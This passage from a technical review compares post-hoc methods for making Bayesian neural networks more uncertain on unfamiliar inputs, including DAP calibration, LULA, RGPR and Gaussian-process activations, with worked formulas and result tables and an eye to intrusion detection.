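DAC can be used with a BNN, for instance by dividing the logarithms of the averaged probabilities by $S(x)$ and applying the softmax again. For network traffic, though, very distant inputs are a problem. Tomani and colleagues normalise the values in each layer before measuring distances. If this means dividing each layer's vector of values by its length, as in the nearest-neighbour detector that inspired DAC, no two points can be more than 2 apart, and the temperature in the example above could never exceed 2.7.

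The logits of a ReLU network can grow without limit, so dividing them by at most 2.7 only delays the rise in confidence. Without normalisation, the temperature could grow as fast as the logits, but the ratio of logits to temperature would then approach a constant, as it does in a BNN with a Gaussian over its weights. For the probabilities to become equal far from the data, the temperature has to grow faster than the logits, for example with the square of the distance.

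## Widening the weight distribution for distant inputs

Distance-Aware Prior (DAP) calibration, a method by Detommaso and colleagues, changes the distribution over a network's weights, whereas UC-BNN and DAC adjust only the network's output. Far from the data, a BNN's uncertainty depends largely on its prior, so DAP calibration uses a wider prior for more distant inputs. The sampled networks' predictions should then differ more for those inputs, which would change both the class probabilities and the epistemic uncertainty.

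### A prior that depends on the input

For a new input $x_*$, the prior over the weights is

$$p(w\mid x_*)=\mathcal N\big(0,\;(s_0+d(x_*))^2 I\big),\qquad d(x_*)=e^{\phi}\,d_0(x_*)$$

Here $s_0$ is the ordinary prior standard deviation, $d_0$ is the distance to the nearest training feature vector, and $\phi$ is a single number that sets the strength of the correction. The identity matrix $I$ means that every weight gets the same standard deviation.

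Since $d$ is zero on the training set, the prior during training is the ordinary one, and so is the posterior. An engineer can therefore train a BNN in the usual way and introduce the wider prior only when the network meets a new input. At that point Bayes' theorem gives a posterior for that input:

$$p(w\mid x_*,D)\propto p(D\mid w)\,p(w\mid x_*)$$

This is an unusual use of Bayes' theorem. In a standard BNN, the posterior describes what the training data imply about the weights, regardless of which input is being predicted. With DAP calibration, two flows at different distances from the training data have different posteriors over the same weights. Detommaso and colleagues compare this to the observer effect in physics. Predicting several flows jointly also gives different results from predicting them one at a time, because the joint prior uses the largest distance in the group. Detommaso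 and colleagues always predict inputs separately.

If the ordinary posterior is an independent Gaussian for each weight, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the widened posterior is also Gaussian. Its precision (1 divided by the variance) is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}-\left(\frac{1}{s_0^2}-\frac{1}{(s_0+d)^2}\right)$$

and its mean is $\mu/\sigma^2$ divided by this precision. With $s_0=1$ and $d=1$, the term in brackets is 0.75, and the effect on three example weights is as follows:

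| How well the data determine the weight | Ordinary mean and standard deviation | Widened mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 and 1 | 0 and 2 |
| Partly | 1 and 0.71 | 1.6 and 0.89 |
| Very precisely | 2 and 0.1 | 2.015 and 0.1004 |

The wide prior mainly affects weights that the training data leave undetermined. Even an infinitely wide prior would raise the standard deviation in the last row only to 0.1005. If the data determine every weight that matters for a distant input, DAP calibration can add almost no uncertainty about that input. UC-BNN avoids this limit because it adds the same correction at a given distance however narrow the posterior is. The difference matters most for large training sets, which determine the weights most precisely.

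### Reweighting the sampled networks

Fitting a new posterior for every input would take far too long. Detommaso and colleagues instead draw $S$ settings of the weights from the ordinary posterior once, and give each sampled network $w_s$ an importance that depends on the input. Both posteriors contain the same likelihood $p(D\mid w)$, which cancels, so the importance is proportional to the ratio of the wide prior to the narrow one:

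$$r_s\;\propto\;\exp\left(\frac{\|w_s\|^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{s_0^2}-\frac{1}{(s_0+d)^2}\right)\right)$$

The predictive distribution is then a weighted average of the sampled networks' predictions, a method called importance sampling. Networks with larger weights contribute more to the average because the wide prior makes large weights more plausible.

The method works well if the sampled networks have similar norms. With $s_0=d=1$, the exponent is 0.375 times the squared norm, so three networks with squared norms of 10, 12 and 14 get 13%, 28% and 59% of the total importance. But if two squared norms differ by 100, the exponents differ by 37.5, and the network with the larger norm counts about 2 × 10¹⁶ times as much as the other.

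A difference of 100 is quite ordinary. If 5,000 weights keep a prior variance of 1 because the data do not determine them, those weights alone give the squared norm a standard deviation of √(2 × 5,000) = 100. Detommaso and colleagues' MNIST network has more than 20,000 weights, many of which connect to pixels near the edge that are nearly always blank.

*Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* (2017) gives a formula for the ratio between the two largest importances when their logarithms are approximately Gaussian. It is $\exp(\sigma g)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logarithms and $g$ is the gap between the two largest of $S$ standard Gaussian draws. For 50 draws the gap averages 0.39. With 5,000 undetermined weights and $s_0=1$, this gives:

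| Distance term $d$ | Standard deviation of the log-importance | Largest importance divided by second largest, at the average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 30 |
| 1 | 37.5 | 2 million |
| Very large | 50 | 300 million |

Widening the prior by just 10% is thus enough for one of the 50 networks to dominate the average, which can reduce the measured disagreement. In the earlier example, two networks that output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) counted equally, and their epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats. That uncertainty falls to 0.017 nats if the first network has 99% of the importance, and to zero if it has all of it. A correction meant to make the BNN more uncertain about distant inputs can therefore remove the disagreement it already had.

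Even without such domination, reweighting cannot add uncertainty that the sampled networks lack. If all 50 networks give a ransomware flow a probability of at least 0.98 of being benign, every weighted average of their predictions is also at least 0.98. The exact widened posterior might include networks that classify the flow as an attack, but reweighting uses only the 50 networks already sampled.

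Drawing more samples is not a practical solution. *Importance Sampling* (2015) reviews results showing that, in high dimensions, the largest share tends to 1 unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension. *Empirical Evaluation of Biased Methods for Alpha Divergence Minimization* (2021) demonstrates this collapse in a closely related case, where both the original and the target distribution are Gaussian. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey of reweighting across the sciences, still treats it as the main difficulty. Also, once $d$ exceeds $0.41\,s_0$, the widened variance of an undetermined weight is more than twice the original, so the variance of the importances is infinite, even for a single weight.

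Detommaso and colleagues acknowledge that importance sampling is unstable and suggest reducing its variance in future work. For a BNN with independent Gaussians over its weights, a simpler remedy is to draw new samples directly from the widened posterior, using the formulas above for each weight's mean and variance. This requires no reweighting. They derive the same widened variances in their appendix, but use them only to compute a constant. However, direct sampling needs a separate set of networks for each input, whereas reweighting reuses one set for all inputs.

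### Choosing the strength of the correction

The scale $\phi$ is the only number to fit. Detommaso and colleagues choose a set of inputs on which the network should be uncertain, and minimise the squared difference between its predicted probabilities for those inputs and equal probabilities for all classes. In regression, they aim for an epistemic variance ten times the 95th percentile of the variances at the training inputs. They mention other options, such as maximising the likelihood of validation data, but found that this one worked best.

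If real out-of-distribution examples are available, they can serve as the chosen inputs. For low-dimensional data, Detommaso and colleagues generate points just outside the training region. They warn that using points too far away would make the correction too weak near the data, because a small $\phi$ would be enough to make very distant points uncertain.

For images, they use validation examples that the network misclassifies, assuming that these tend to lie farther from the training data. The distances of the misclassified MNIST digits support this. They held out 1,000 images from each dataset, so the fit relied on about 34 misclassified digits for MNIST and 48 misclassified photographs for CIFAR-10. That can be enough because the method fits only one number.

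However, some misclassified inputs are merely ambiguous. If a flow resembles two kinds of attack and lies very close to the training data, $\phi$ has to be large for the wider prior to affect it. The same large $\phi$ also widens the prior for correctly classified flows nearby, and the loss doesn't penalise this because it includes no correctly classified inputs. UC-BNN leaves familiar flows alone below a cut-off $D$. DAP calibration has no equivalent cut-off, so any input whose feature vector doesn't exactly match a training input's gets a somewhat wider prior.

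The fitted correction can be very small. In a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes, the best $\phi$ was −4.85, which multiplies every distance by 0.0078. With the standard prior of $s_0=1$, the prior is only 8% wider for a point 10 units from the nearest training point. Small corrections like this also keep the reweighting more stable, at least for inputs that are not too far away.

### Results

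Detommaso and colleagues applied DAP calibration to BNNs they had trained by variational inference. They used 50 sampled networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) and 20 for CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROCs. Omniglot contains handwritten characters from many alphabets.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Variational BNN | With DAP calibration | DDU | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
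| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.879 | 0.963 | 0.944 | 0.906 |
| MNIST | SVHN | 0.985 | 0.989 | 0.914 | 0.931 |
| MNIST | Omniglot | 0.900 | 0.952 | 0.929 | 0.947 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.703 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.917 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.967 | 0.952 | 0.970 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.907 | 0.910 | 0.906 | 0.909 |

The improvements are large where the variational BNN did badly, above all on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST. Where the BNN already did well, DAP calibration made little difference, and on CIFAR-10 against SVHN it made detection worse. Accuracy on familiar images changed by at most 0.05 percentage points in every case. The results have no error bars, so differences of half a point, as on CIFAR-100, may be due to chance.

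Detommaso and colleagues suggest that DAP calibration did worse than the original BNN on SVHN perhaps because no value of $\phi$ could have improved on it. But the correction disappears as $\phi$ becomes very negative, so some value must at least match the original BNN when both are scored the same way. Either the misclassified photographs led to a poor choice of $\phi$, or the difference came from the scoring. They scored DAP calibration by confidence and the variational BNN by entropy, which also makes the other comparisons less reliable.

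It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the wider distribution over weights. DAP calibration and DDU take their feature vectors from the same trained network, and on Fashion-MNIST both reach 0.997 from very different starting points. Distance alone might do just as well, but the paper doesn't test $d_0$ as a score by itself.

The way the importances are normalized could make the confidence score behave like a plain distance. One can rescale them to add up to 1 across the sampled networks, or multiply them by an exact constant that makes them average 1 over infinitely many samples. Detommaso and colleagues describe both approaches but do not specify which they used for the images. With the exact constant, 5,000 undetermined weights and $d=0.1$, the average importance over 50 samples will usually be less than a billionth. The estimated class "probabilities" then add up to almost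 zero, so the confidence is close to zero for every distant input, whatever the networks predict. This would help a detector, but the low confidence would come from sampling error and not from disagreement between networks.

The regression results are weaker. In the five UCI "gap" datasets, the test data come from the middle of each input's range, which the training data omit. DAP calibration clearly improved the test likelihood only on the naval dataset, where the variational BNN had failed completely. On Boston, concrete, energy and red wine, it improved the likelihood little and often gave the same solution as before. The correction did no obvious harm where it was not needed, which is a useful safety property, but four of the five datasets provide little evidence of a benefit.

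### Hidden units that affect only the uncertainty

*Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) introduces LULA, a method that changes the distribution over the weights without reweighting. LULA adds hidden units to a trained network. The new units receive signals from the existing ones, but all the weights from the new units to the original units and to the outputs are zero, so the network's output stays the same.

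A Laplace approximation places a Gaussian around each trained weight, including those that are zero. In a sampled network these weights are no longer exactly zero, so the new units do influence its output. If the new units are all in the last hidden layer, and the approximation treats the weights as independent, the added variance of one output is

$$\sum_j h_j(x)^2\,\sigma_j^2$$

where $h_j(x)$ is the value of new unit $j$ and $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of the weight from that unit to the output.

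The variance of a unit's outgoing weight is small if the unit is active on the training data, because the data then determine that weight. Consider a regression network with a noise variance of 1, a prior variance of 1 and 1,000 training inputs. If a unit has the value 1 on every training input, the variance of its outgoing weight is 1/(1 + 1,000), or about 0.001. If a second unit is zero on all of them, the variance of its outgoing weight stays at 1. On a distant input where both units have the value 3, the first adds 0.009 to the variance of the output and the second adds 9. In a two-class network, an added variance of 9 would lower the probability for a logit of 4 from 0.98 to about 0.87.

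Useful units are therefore inactive on familiar inputs and strongly active on unfamiliar ones. Kristiadi and colleagues find them by minimising

$$\text{average entropy on familiar inputs}-\text{average entropy on outliers}$$

Only the weights leading into the new units change during this training. Recomputing the full Laplace approximation at every step would be slow, so the method uses a rough diagonal version based on one small batch of data, and computes the proper approximation once at the end.

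This method does not explicitly use distance from the training data, so whether uncertainty rises with distance depends on which units training produces. A new ReLU unit's value can grow at most in proportion to distance, so the variance it adds grows at most with the square of the distance. As in other ReLU networks with a Gaussian over the weights, confidence far from the data can then level off at a value higher than equal class probabilities would give.

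### How well the added units work

For the image experiments, Kristiadi and colleagues used shrunken ImageNet photographs as outliers. They tested each network on six other sets of images and reported the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. They appear to count familiar images as positives, the reverse of the convention used so far. If so, the figures below give the percentage of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts as familiar when it wrongly flags 5% of the familiar ones. The "tuned prior" columns show results when one prior variance for the last layer is chosen using the same kind of outliers.

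| Familiar data | Laplace | Laplace with LULA | Tuned prior | Tuned prior with LULA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.9 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| SVHN | 25.5 | 21.1 | 22.0 | 19.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.5 | 39.5 | 23.7 | 22.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.3 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 68.4 |

The new units improved the average in seven of eight comparisons. However, nearly four-fifths of the gain on CIFAR-10 came from one test set, images of uniform random noise, where the error fell from 73.9% to 31.3%. On the other five test sets, it fell by an average of only 2.3 points. On CIFAR-100, more than four-fifths of the gain came from two kinds of noise. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC stayed at 0.901.

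LULA thus helps most with inputs that look nothing like the training data. It might make an intrusion detector less confident about a traffic flow with absurd values, but not help it much in catching an attack that resembles normal traffic.

The CIFAR-10 row also shows that a less flexible method can do better. Choosing a single prior variance lowered the error to 23.7%, much further than training hundreds of new units did. LULA can be added after that choice, but on CIFAR-10 this lowered the error by less than a point. A deep ensemble of five networks did worse than LULA on CIFAR-10, with an error of 47.6%, but better on the other three datasets.

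On familiar images, accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points. The ECE improved on three datasets, for instance from 10.9% to 7.5% on CIFAR-10, but worsened from 12.6% to 14.8% on MNIST.

In Kristiadi and colleagues' regression tests on seven UCI datasets, the average predictive standard deviation on outliers rose for every dataset, including from 187 to 21,383 on wine. But they drew the test outliers from the same uniform distribution as the training outliers, so this doesn't show that the units respond to other kinds of unfamiliar input. The standard deviation also rose on ordinary test data, which is a drawback. The increase was between 3% and 34% on six datasets and 62% on concrete (from 10.4 to 16.9).

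### How much each method needs to know about unfamiliar inputs

LULA needs an explicit set of outliers, because without them the training objective would reward only confidence. For photographs, ImageNet is a convenient source, but network traffic has no obvious equivalent. An engineer could generate random flow records or hold back some known attacks, but either choice influences which kinds of unfamiliar input the network learns to be uncertain about.

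DAP calibration does not need outliers because misclassified validation inputs are enough to fit its one parameter. The form of the correction is fixed in advance, so it always widens the prior with distance, even in directions that none of those inputs represent. It therefore depends less on the examples than LULA does, but more on whether distance between feature vectors is a good measure of unfamiliarity. UC-BNN needs only the distances of known validation flows, without any outliers or misclassified inputs.

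Like LULA, some later methods need examples of unfamiliar data. *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (2025) trains a second network to predict the variance of the first network's errors from the input and the first network's prediction. Its theoretical result on separating noise from unfamiliarity assumes sufficiently diverse examples of both familiar and unfamiliar data.

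### Later ways to adapt the distribution to each input

*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) introduces a method called VIDS. It keeps DAP calibration's central idea, a prior over the weights that depends on the new input, but learns the resulting posterior instead of reweighting samples. VIDS takes the features from a trained network and trains a second network that maps the new input's feature vector and a summary of the training features to a mean and a variance for every weight in the prediction layer. Each input gets its own Gaussian, and sampling from it directly avoids the collapse of importance sampling.

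The prior is also different. For two classes, the new input multiplies the prior by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that a network with given weights assigns to one class for that input. This factor is 0.25 if $p=0.5$ and 0.0099 if $p=0.99$, so the prior favours the undecided network over the confident one by a factor of about 25. This prior raises total uncertainty by making each sampled network less confident, whereas DAP calibration is meant to make the networks disagree. A detector that relies on epistemic uncertainty might therefore benefit less from this prior.

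VIDS needs no outliers. It draws many small samples from the training data and trains the second network to do well on all of them. The samples differ in composition by chance. For example, if injection attacks make up 4% of the training flows, a sample of 20 flows contains none of them 44% of the time and at least three about 4% of the time. This variation mimics a change in the mix of known traffic, but no sample can contain ransomware if the training data have none.

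In one experiment, Slavutsky and Blei trained models on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, 90% clean and 10% corrupted, and reversed the proportions in the test set. VIDS had the highest accuracy in this and their other real-data classification tests. They did not measure how well its uncertainty separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, so its results can't be compared with the AUROCs above.

Slavutsky and Blei also object to fixed distances. If the training data for a two-class problem lie near the boundary between the classes, a network can correctly classify inputs more extreme than any it was trained on, but if the data contain only the extremes, its predictions between them are much less reliable. Uncertainty that depends only on distance doesn't distinguish these cases. This is a good argument when the same pattern continues beyond the data, but a new attack may not follow that pattern.

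For regression problems, *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) also makes the weight distribution depend on the current input. It learns this dependence during training, so it cannot correct an existing BNN.

*TULiP* (2025) is closer to a post-hoc correction. It estimates how much a trained network's outputs would vary if its weights were perturbed and, unlike DAP calibration, does not require the original training data. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) leaves the weights fixed and puts the uncertainty on the network's activations.

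Other recent work suggests that a well-chosen ordinary prior may achieve part of the benefit. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026) uses no validation data or outliers to set a single prior variance for the small set of extra weights used to fine-tune a language model. On three sentiment classification tasks, the model's epistemic uncertainty detected news articles with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.81. In 30 of 34 runs, the AUROC was higher than with a prior variance chosen on validation data. On a fourth task, news classification, choosing the variance on validation data worked better.

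*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) tested whether eight methods produce a variance that grows with distance from the data, which were three clusters of points in two dimensions. It reports that three of them do, two of which are linear models built on an already trained network. The test extended only 1 unit beyond the range of the data, so it provides little evidence about very distant inputs. In the two linear models, rescaling the prior rescales the predictive variance. Widening the prior's standard deviation from $s_0$ to $s_0+d$ would multiply the variance by $(1+d/s_0)^2$, so a distance-aware prior would need no importance sampling in these models.

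## Adding variance with a Gaussian process

DAP calibration and LULA raise uncertainty by changing the distribution over a network's weights. A Gaussian process (GP) can instead add variance directly to the network's outputs or hidden units, leaving that distribution unchanged.

*Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) defines a GP as a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. With the RBF kernel described earlier, the variance is small near observed inputs and larger farther away. For example, with a prior variance of 1, a length scale of 1 and noise-free observations at 0 and 4, the variance is 0.22 at 0.5, 0.96 at 2 (the middle of the gap) and almost exactly 1 at 10. It never exceeds the prior variance.

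*Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) notes that computing this variance needs only straightforward matrix operations. However, the matrix has a row and a column for every training input. With 100,000 inputs, it has 10 billion entries, so a practical method has to avoid building it.

### Infinitely many ReLU features

*A Framework and Benchmark for Deep Batch Active Learning for Regression* (2022) describes a GP in a second way, as Bayesian linear regression on a set of features. The function is a weighted sum of the features, and the weights have independent Gaussian priors. The function's prior variance at an input is the sum of the squared feature values, each multiplied by the variance of its weight. The features therefore determine how fast the variance grows.

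Kristiadi and colleagues use this in their infinite-feature extension, which they call ReLU-GP residual (RGPR). For a single positive input $x$, the features are ReLUs of the form $\max(0, x-c)$, with the starting points $c$ evenly spaced from zero upwards. As the spacing shrinks, and the variance of each weight shrinks in proportion, the sum becomes an integral:

$$\sigma^2\int_0^x (x-c)^2\,dc=\frac{\sigma^2x^3}{3}$$

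The constant $\sigma^2$ sets the strength of the correction. The variance is cubic because the number of active features grows in proportion to $x$, and each contributes an amount that grows with $(x-c)^2$. If the features stopped at $c=10$, no new ones would become active beyond that point, and the variance would grow about 110-fold between $x=100$ and $x=1{,}000$, compared with 1,000-fold for the infinite set. An ordinary network has this limitation because it has a finite number of units.

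A mirrored set of features covers negative inputs. For inputs with several values, RGPR averages the variances over them, so one extreme value is enough to add uncertainty. If a flow record has 40 scaled fields, one equal to 30 and the rest zero, the added variance is $9{,}000\sigma^2/40=225\sigma^2$. Multiplying the variances would give zero, because the other 39 fields each have zero variance.

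Centring and scaling the inputs puts the training data near the origin, where the new GP is almost zero. The training labels then carry almost no information about the GP, so its posterior is nearly the same as its prior, and the GP can be added after the BNN is trained. To make a prediction without building a large matrix, one samples a network from the BNN as usual and adds independent Gaussian noise to each logit, with the variance that the formula gives.

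Like RGPR's features, LULA's extra units are barely active on familiar inputs and active on unfamiliar ones. LULA learns this behaviour by training on outliers, while RGPR gets it from the position of its features.

### Why cubic growth is enough

Without the extension, a BNN's confidence levels off far from the data because the logit's variance grows only with the square of the distance. In the earlier two-class example, the mean was $m=2t$ and the variance $v=t^2$. With an added cubic term, the variance is $v=t^2+t^3$, and the same approximation gives

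$$p\approx\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{2t}{\sqrt{1+\pi(t^2+t^3)/8}}\right)$$

For large $t$, the numerator grows as $t$ and the denominator as $t^{1.5}$. Their ratio shrinks towards zero, roughly as $3.19/\sqrt t$, so the probability approaches 0.5. The last column of the table shows the effect of a cubic term 1,000 times weaker.

| $t$ | $v=t^2$ | $v=t^2+t^3$ | $v=t^2+0.001t^3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
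| 1 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.72 |

The sampled networks also disagree more. At $t=100$, the logit is negative in 42% of samples, compared with 2.3% without the cubic term. Most of the new uncertainty is therefore epistemic, the kind needed to detect unfamiliar inputs.

Kristiadi and colleagues prove that, for any number of classes $C$, the probability of every class approaches $1/C$ as one multiplies any nonzero input by a growing number $t$. The proof treats the network as linear in its weights and uses the approximation above, but neither assumption seems essential. The logits of every sampled ReLU network grow at most in proportion to $t$, so noise that grows with $t^{1.5}$ must eventually dominate them.

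However, the theorem applies only in the limit, so the network can remain confident on moderately distant inputs. The theorem holds for every positive $\sigma^2$, so it covers even the weak cubic term in the last column, which has almost no effect at $t=100$. Even with the stronger term, confidence rises slightly before it falls, peaking at 0.84 near $t=1.7$.

To add more variance at moderate distances, RGPR applies the same formula to the values in the hidden layers, with a separate strength for each layer, and sums the variances. An input with ordinary pixel values can then gain variance if its hidden values are unusual. RGPR sets the strengths using 2,000 validation images, either by maximising the likelihood of their labels alone or by also rewarding equal class probabilities on artificial noise images.

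The fitted strengths can be tiny. For MNIST, likelihood tuning gave the pixel term a $\sigma^2$ of $3.4\times10^{-8}$, so every pixel would have to be about 960 scaled units from zero before that term added a variance of 10. The term for the last hidden layer had a $\sigma^2$ of 0.0024 and would add the same variance at about 23 units.

Like UC-BNN's single Gaussian, RGPR measures distance from the centre of the data, so it too can miss inputs in the gap between two classes. The limit theorem doesn't cover these inputs because they are not far from the centre.

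### Results for the infinite-feature extension

In the test closest to the theorem, Kristiadi and colleagues multiplied uniform noise images by 2,000. With a Laplace approximation that keeps some correlations between weights, mean confidence was 64.5% for a CIFAR-10 network and 63.4% for an SVHN network. RGPR lowered these to 29.9% and 27.5%. With SWAG, which estimates the weight distribution from the path of training, RGPR lowered confidence from 63.5% to 29.3% for CIFAR-10 and from 50.2% to 27.5% for SVHN.

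These results exceed the ideal of 10% for ten classes mostly because of sampling error, as each prediction averaged only ten samples. If ten samples each pick one of ten classes at random, the most common class gets 27.5% of the picks on average. More samples should reduce the gap.

A regression test shows why the choice of kernel matters. On housing data, a sparse GP, which summarises the training data with a small set of points, had a mean predictive standard deviation of 0.64 on familiar inputs and only 2.5 on inputs scaled by 2,000. Adding RGPR raised the standard deviation on the scaled inputs to 1,974 and left it unchanged on familiar ones. The sparse GP's standard deviation most likely stayed low on the scaled inputs because its kernel limits its variance to a fixed prior value, as the RBF kernel does.

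The next table covers less extreme inputs. As in the LULA results, the figures give the percentage of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when it wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. They are averages over five test sets, calculated from the separate results for each set. (The paper's own summary table gives slightly different averages.)

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
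| Ordinary network | 33.8 | 43.0 | 18.7 | 69.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 27.7 | 55.1 | 11.7 | 74.6 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 29.8 | 32.9 | 16.6 | 66.9 |
| With RGPR, likelihood tuning | 4.7 | 32.6 | 14.4 | 62.6 |
| With RGPR, tuning with noise images | 4.3 | 27.2 | 9.3 | 60.6 |

RGPR improved every average, but mostly because of images that look nothing like the training data. On MNIST, about four-fifths of the gain came from uniform noise, where the error fell from 99.7% to zero. On handwritten letters, likelihood tuning lowered the error only from 23.3% to 21.9%. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, RGPR made detection slightly worse on all three sets of photographs and better on clothing images and noise.

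A test on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs supports the same conclusion. Averaged over all corruptions, the ECE was 8.0% for last-layer Laplace alone, 7.9% with RGPR tuned using the likelihood, and 9.5% with RGPR when the tuning included noise images. RGPR helped more on rotated digits, where it consistently improved on last-layer Laplace.

Tuning with noise images also made the probabilities on familiar photographs less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the ECE rose from 2.8% to 12.5%, compared with 3.6% for likelihood tuning. The network still labelled about 94% of the images correctly, but its mean confidence fell from 93.4% to 85.9%. Tuning with shrunken ImageNet photographs raised the ECE further, to 20.3%, and also worsened detection on CIFAR-10.

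Kristiadi and colleagues explain that a single strength per layer cannot give high variance to outliers and low variance to nearby training data. They recommend likelihood tuning when calibration on familiar data matters more.

### A Gaussian process for each activation

Gaussian Process Activations (GAPA) adds variance inside the network by replacing the activation function of each unit in the first hidden layer with a Gaussian process (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2025, *Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Pre-Trained Neural Networks via Activation-Level Gaussian Processes*). Each Gaussian process has the original activation as its mean, so the network's mean predictions stay the same.

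Let $\phi$ be the activation function and $z$ the value that enters it. One pass through the training set gives a list of such values, $Z$. The GP starts with $\phi$ as its prior mean and treats $\phi(Z)$ as its observations. Its posterior mean is

$$\mu(z)=\phi(z)+k(z,Z)\,[K+\sigma_n^2I]^{-1}\big(\phi(Z)-\phi(Z)\big)=\phi(z)$$

where $K$ is the kernel matrix for the listed values and $\sigma_n^2$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The observations agree exactly with the prior mean, so they never change it. They do reduce the variance near the listed values, as in any GP.

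The variance added by the Gaussian process is better understood as a measure of distance from the training data, which the rest of the network can convert into uncertainty about the output. It doesn't represent doubt about the ReLU itself, which turns 100 into 100 whether or not 100 occurred in training. Experiments are needed to test whether the resulting uncertainty matches the network's actual errors.

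The 2025 version gives each unit a one-dimensional GP, which responds only to that unit's own input. Suppose that in training, two units always receive either both 0 or both 5. A new input that gives one unit 0 and the other 5 is unusual, but each GP has a training observation at the value its unit receives, so it adds almost no variance.

The 2026 version, in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, fixes this by measuring distance between a layer's whole input vectors. It can also be placed in any layer, or in several.

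The 2025 and 2026 versions also choose the kernel's settings differently. In 2025, Bergna and colleagues tested one variant that computes the settings from simple statistics and then fits a scale and an offset for the output variance. Another variant learns the settings by gradient descent with the network's weights fixed. The 2026 version uses only statistics. It sets the RBF kernel's length scale to the median distance between pairs of training inputs, and the kernel's prior variance for each unit to the variance of that unit's values over the training set.

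### Inducing points and nearest neighbours

Bergna and colleagues named slow GP calculations as the main limitation of their first version. The 2026 version shortens them in two steps.

The method first compresses the stored vectors by grouping them into clusters with k-means. The cluster centres become the inducing points, which replace the full training set. At prediction time, the method finds the 50 inducing points nearest to each new input and computes the GP variance from those alone, so the matrix has only 50 rows and columns.

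Leaving out points never lowers the variance, because more observations never make a GP less certain. The 2026 paper proves this and calls the approximation conservative. But the proof compares the 50 neighbours with the full set of inducing points, not with the original training vectors. A cluster centre can lie in a gap with no training vectors, and the GP would then be too certain there.

With a single neighbour at distance $d$, a length scale $\ell$ and a prior variance $c^2$, the variance is almost exactly

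$$c^2\left(1-e^{-d^2/\ell^2}\right)$$

With one neighbour, the added variance is just the distance to the nearest stored point on a different scale. It reaches 22% of the prior variance at a distance of half a length scale, 63% at one and 98% at two. In a test with MNIST as the familiar data and images of clothing as the unfamiliar data, one neighbour gave an AUROC of about 0.950 and 500 neighbours gave 0.963, so most of the benefit for detecting unfamiliar data seems to come from nearest-neighbour distance. The extra neighbours helped calibration more, lowering the ECE from about 6.2% to 1.5%.

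### Passing the variance forward

After a GP layer, the network computes a mean and a variance for every unit. It computes the means with the original calculation and the variances with separate rules, so a single pass gives both.

In a linear layer, each output's variance is the sum of the input variances, each multiplied by the square of its weight. If the weights are 2 and −1 and the input variances are 0.5 and 1, the output variance is 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 3. This rule ignores correlations between units. If two units always vary together by the same amount and both have a weight of 1, the true output variance is twice what the rule gives.

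At an ordinary activation function, the method multiplies the variance by the square of the function's slope at the mean input. A tanh unit with a mean input of 2 keeps only 0.5% of its variance, because the function is nearly flat there. The rule is rough for ReLUs. If a unit's input has a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 5, the slope at the mean is zero and all the variance disappears, although the input is positive nearly half the time.

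In a network with several GP layers, each one adds its own variance to the variance from the previous layer. Language models also require a rule for passing variance through attention, the step that combines information from different words. The 2026 paper treats the attention weights as fixed and passes on only the variance of the values they combine. A more complete rule made the variance grow too quickly over many layers.

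In classification, the last step divides each mean logit by $\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}$, as before, where $v$ is that logit's variance, and then applies the softmax. The variances can differ between classes, so this step can change the most probable label. For example, mean logits of 3 and 2.5 with variances of 10 and 0 become 1.35 and 2.5, which makes the second class the most probable. GAPA is guaranteed to preserve the network's label only if one reads it from the mean logits.

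### Results for regression

The 2025 paper tested only regression, on three large datasets of flight delays, song release years and taxi journeys. The variant with learned settings did best on taxi journeys by all three measures. On the other two datasets, it had a worse negative log-likelihood than VaLLA, a variational form of the Laplace approximation.

*Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* repeats these tests with the newer version. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) penalises predictions that assign low probability to the true value, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends average absolute error to predicted distributions. Lower is better for both.

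| Method | NLL: flights | Songs | Taxis | CRPS: flights | Songs | Taxis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 5.121 | 3.673 | 3.775 | 18.695 | 5.023 | 3.755 |
| Deep ensemble | 5.053 | 3.639 | 3.631 | 18.205 | 4.833 | 3.384 |
| VaLLA, 200 inducing points | 4.965 | 3.485 | 3.232 | 18.788 | 4.970 | 3.979 |
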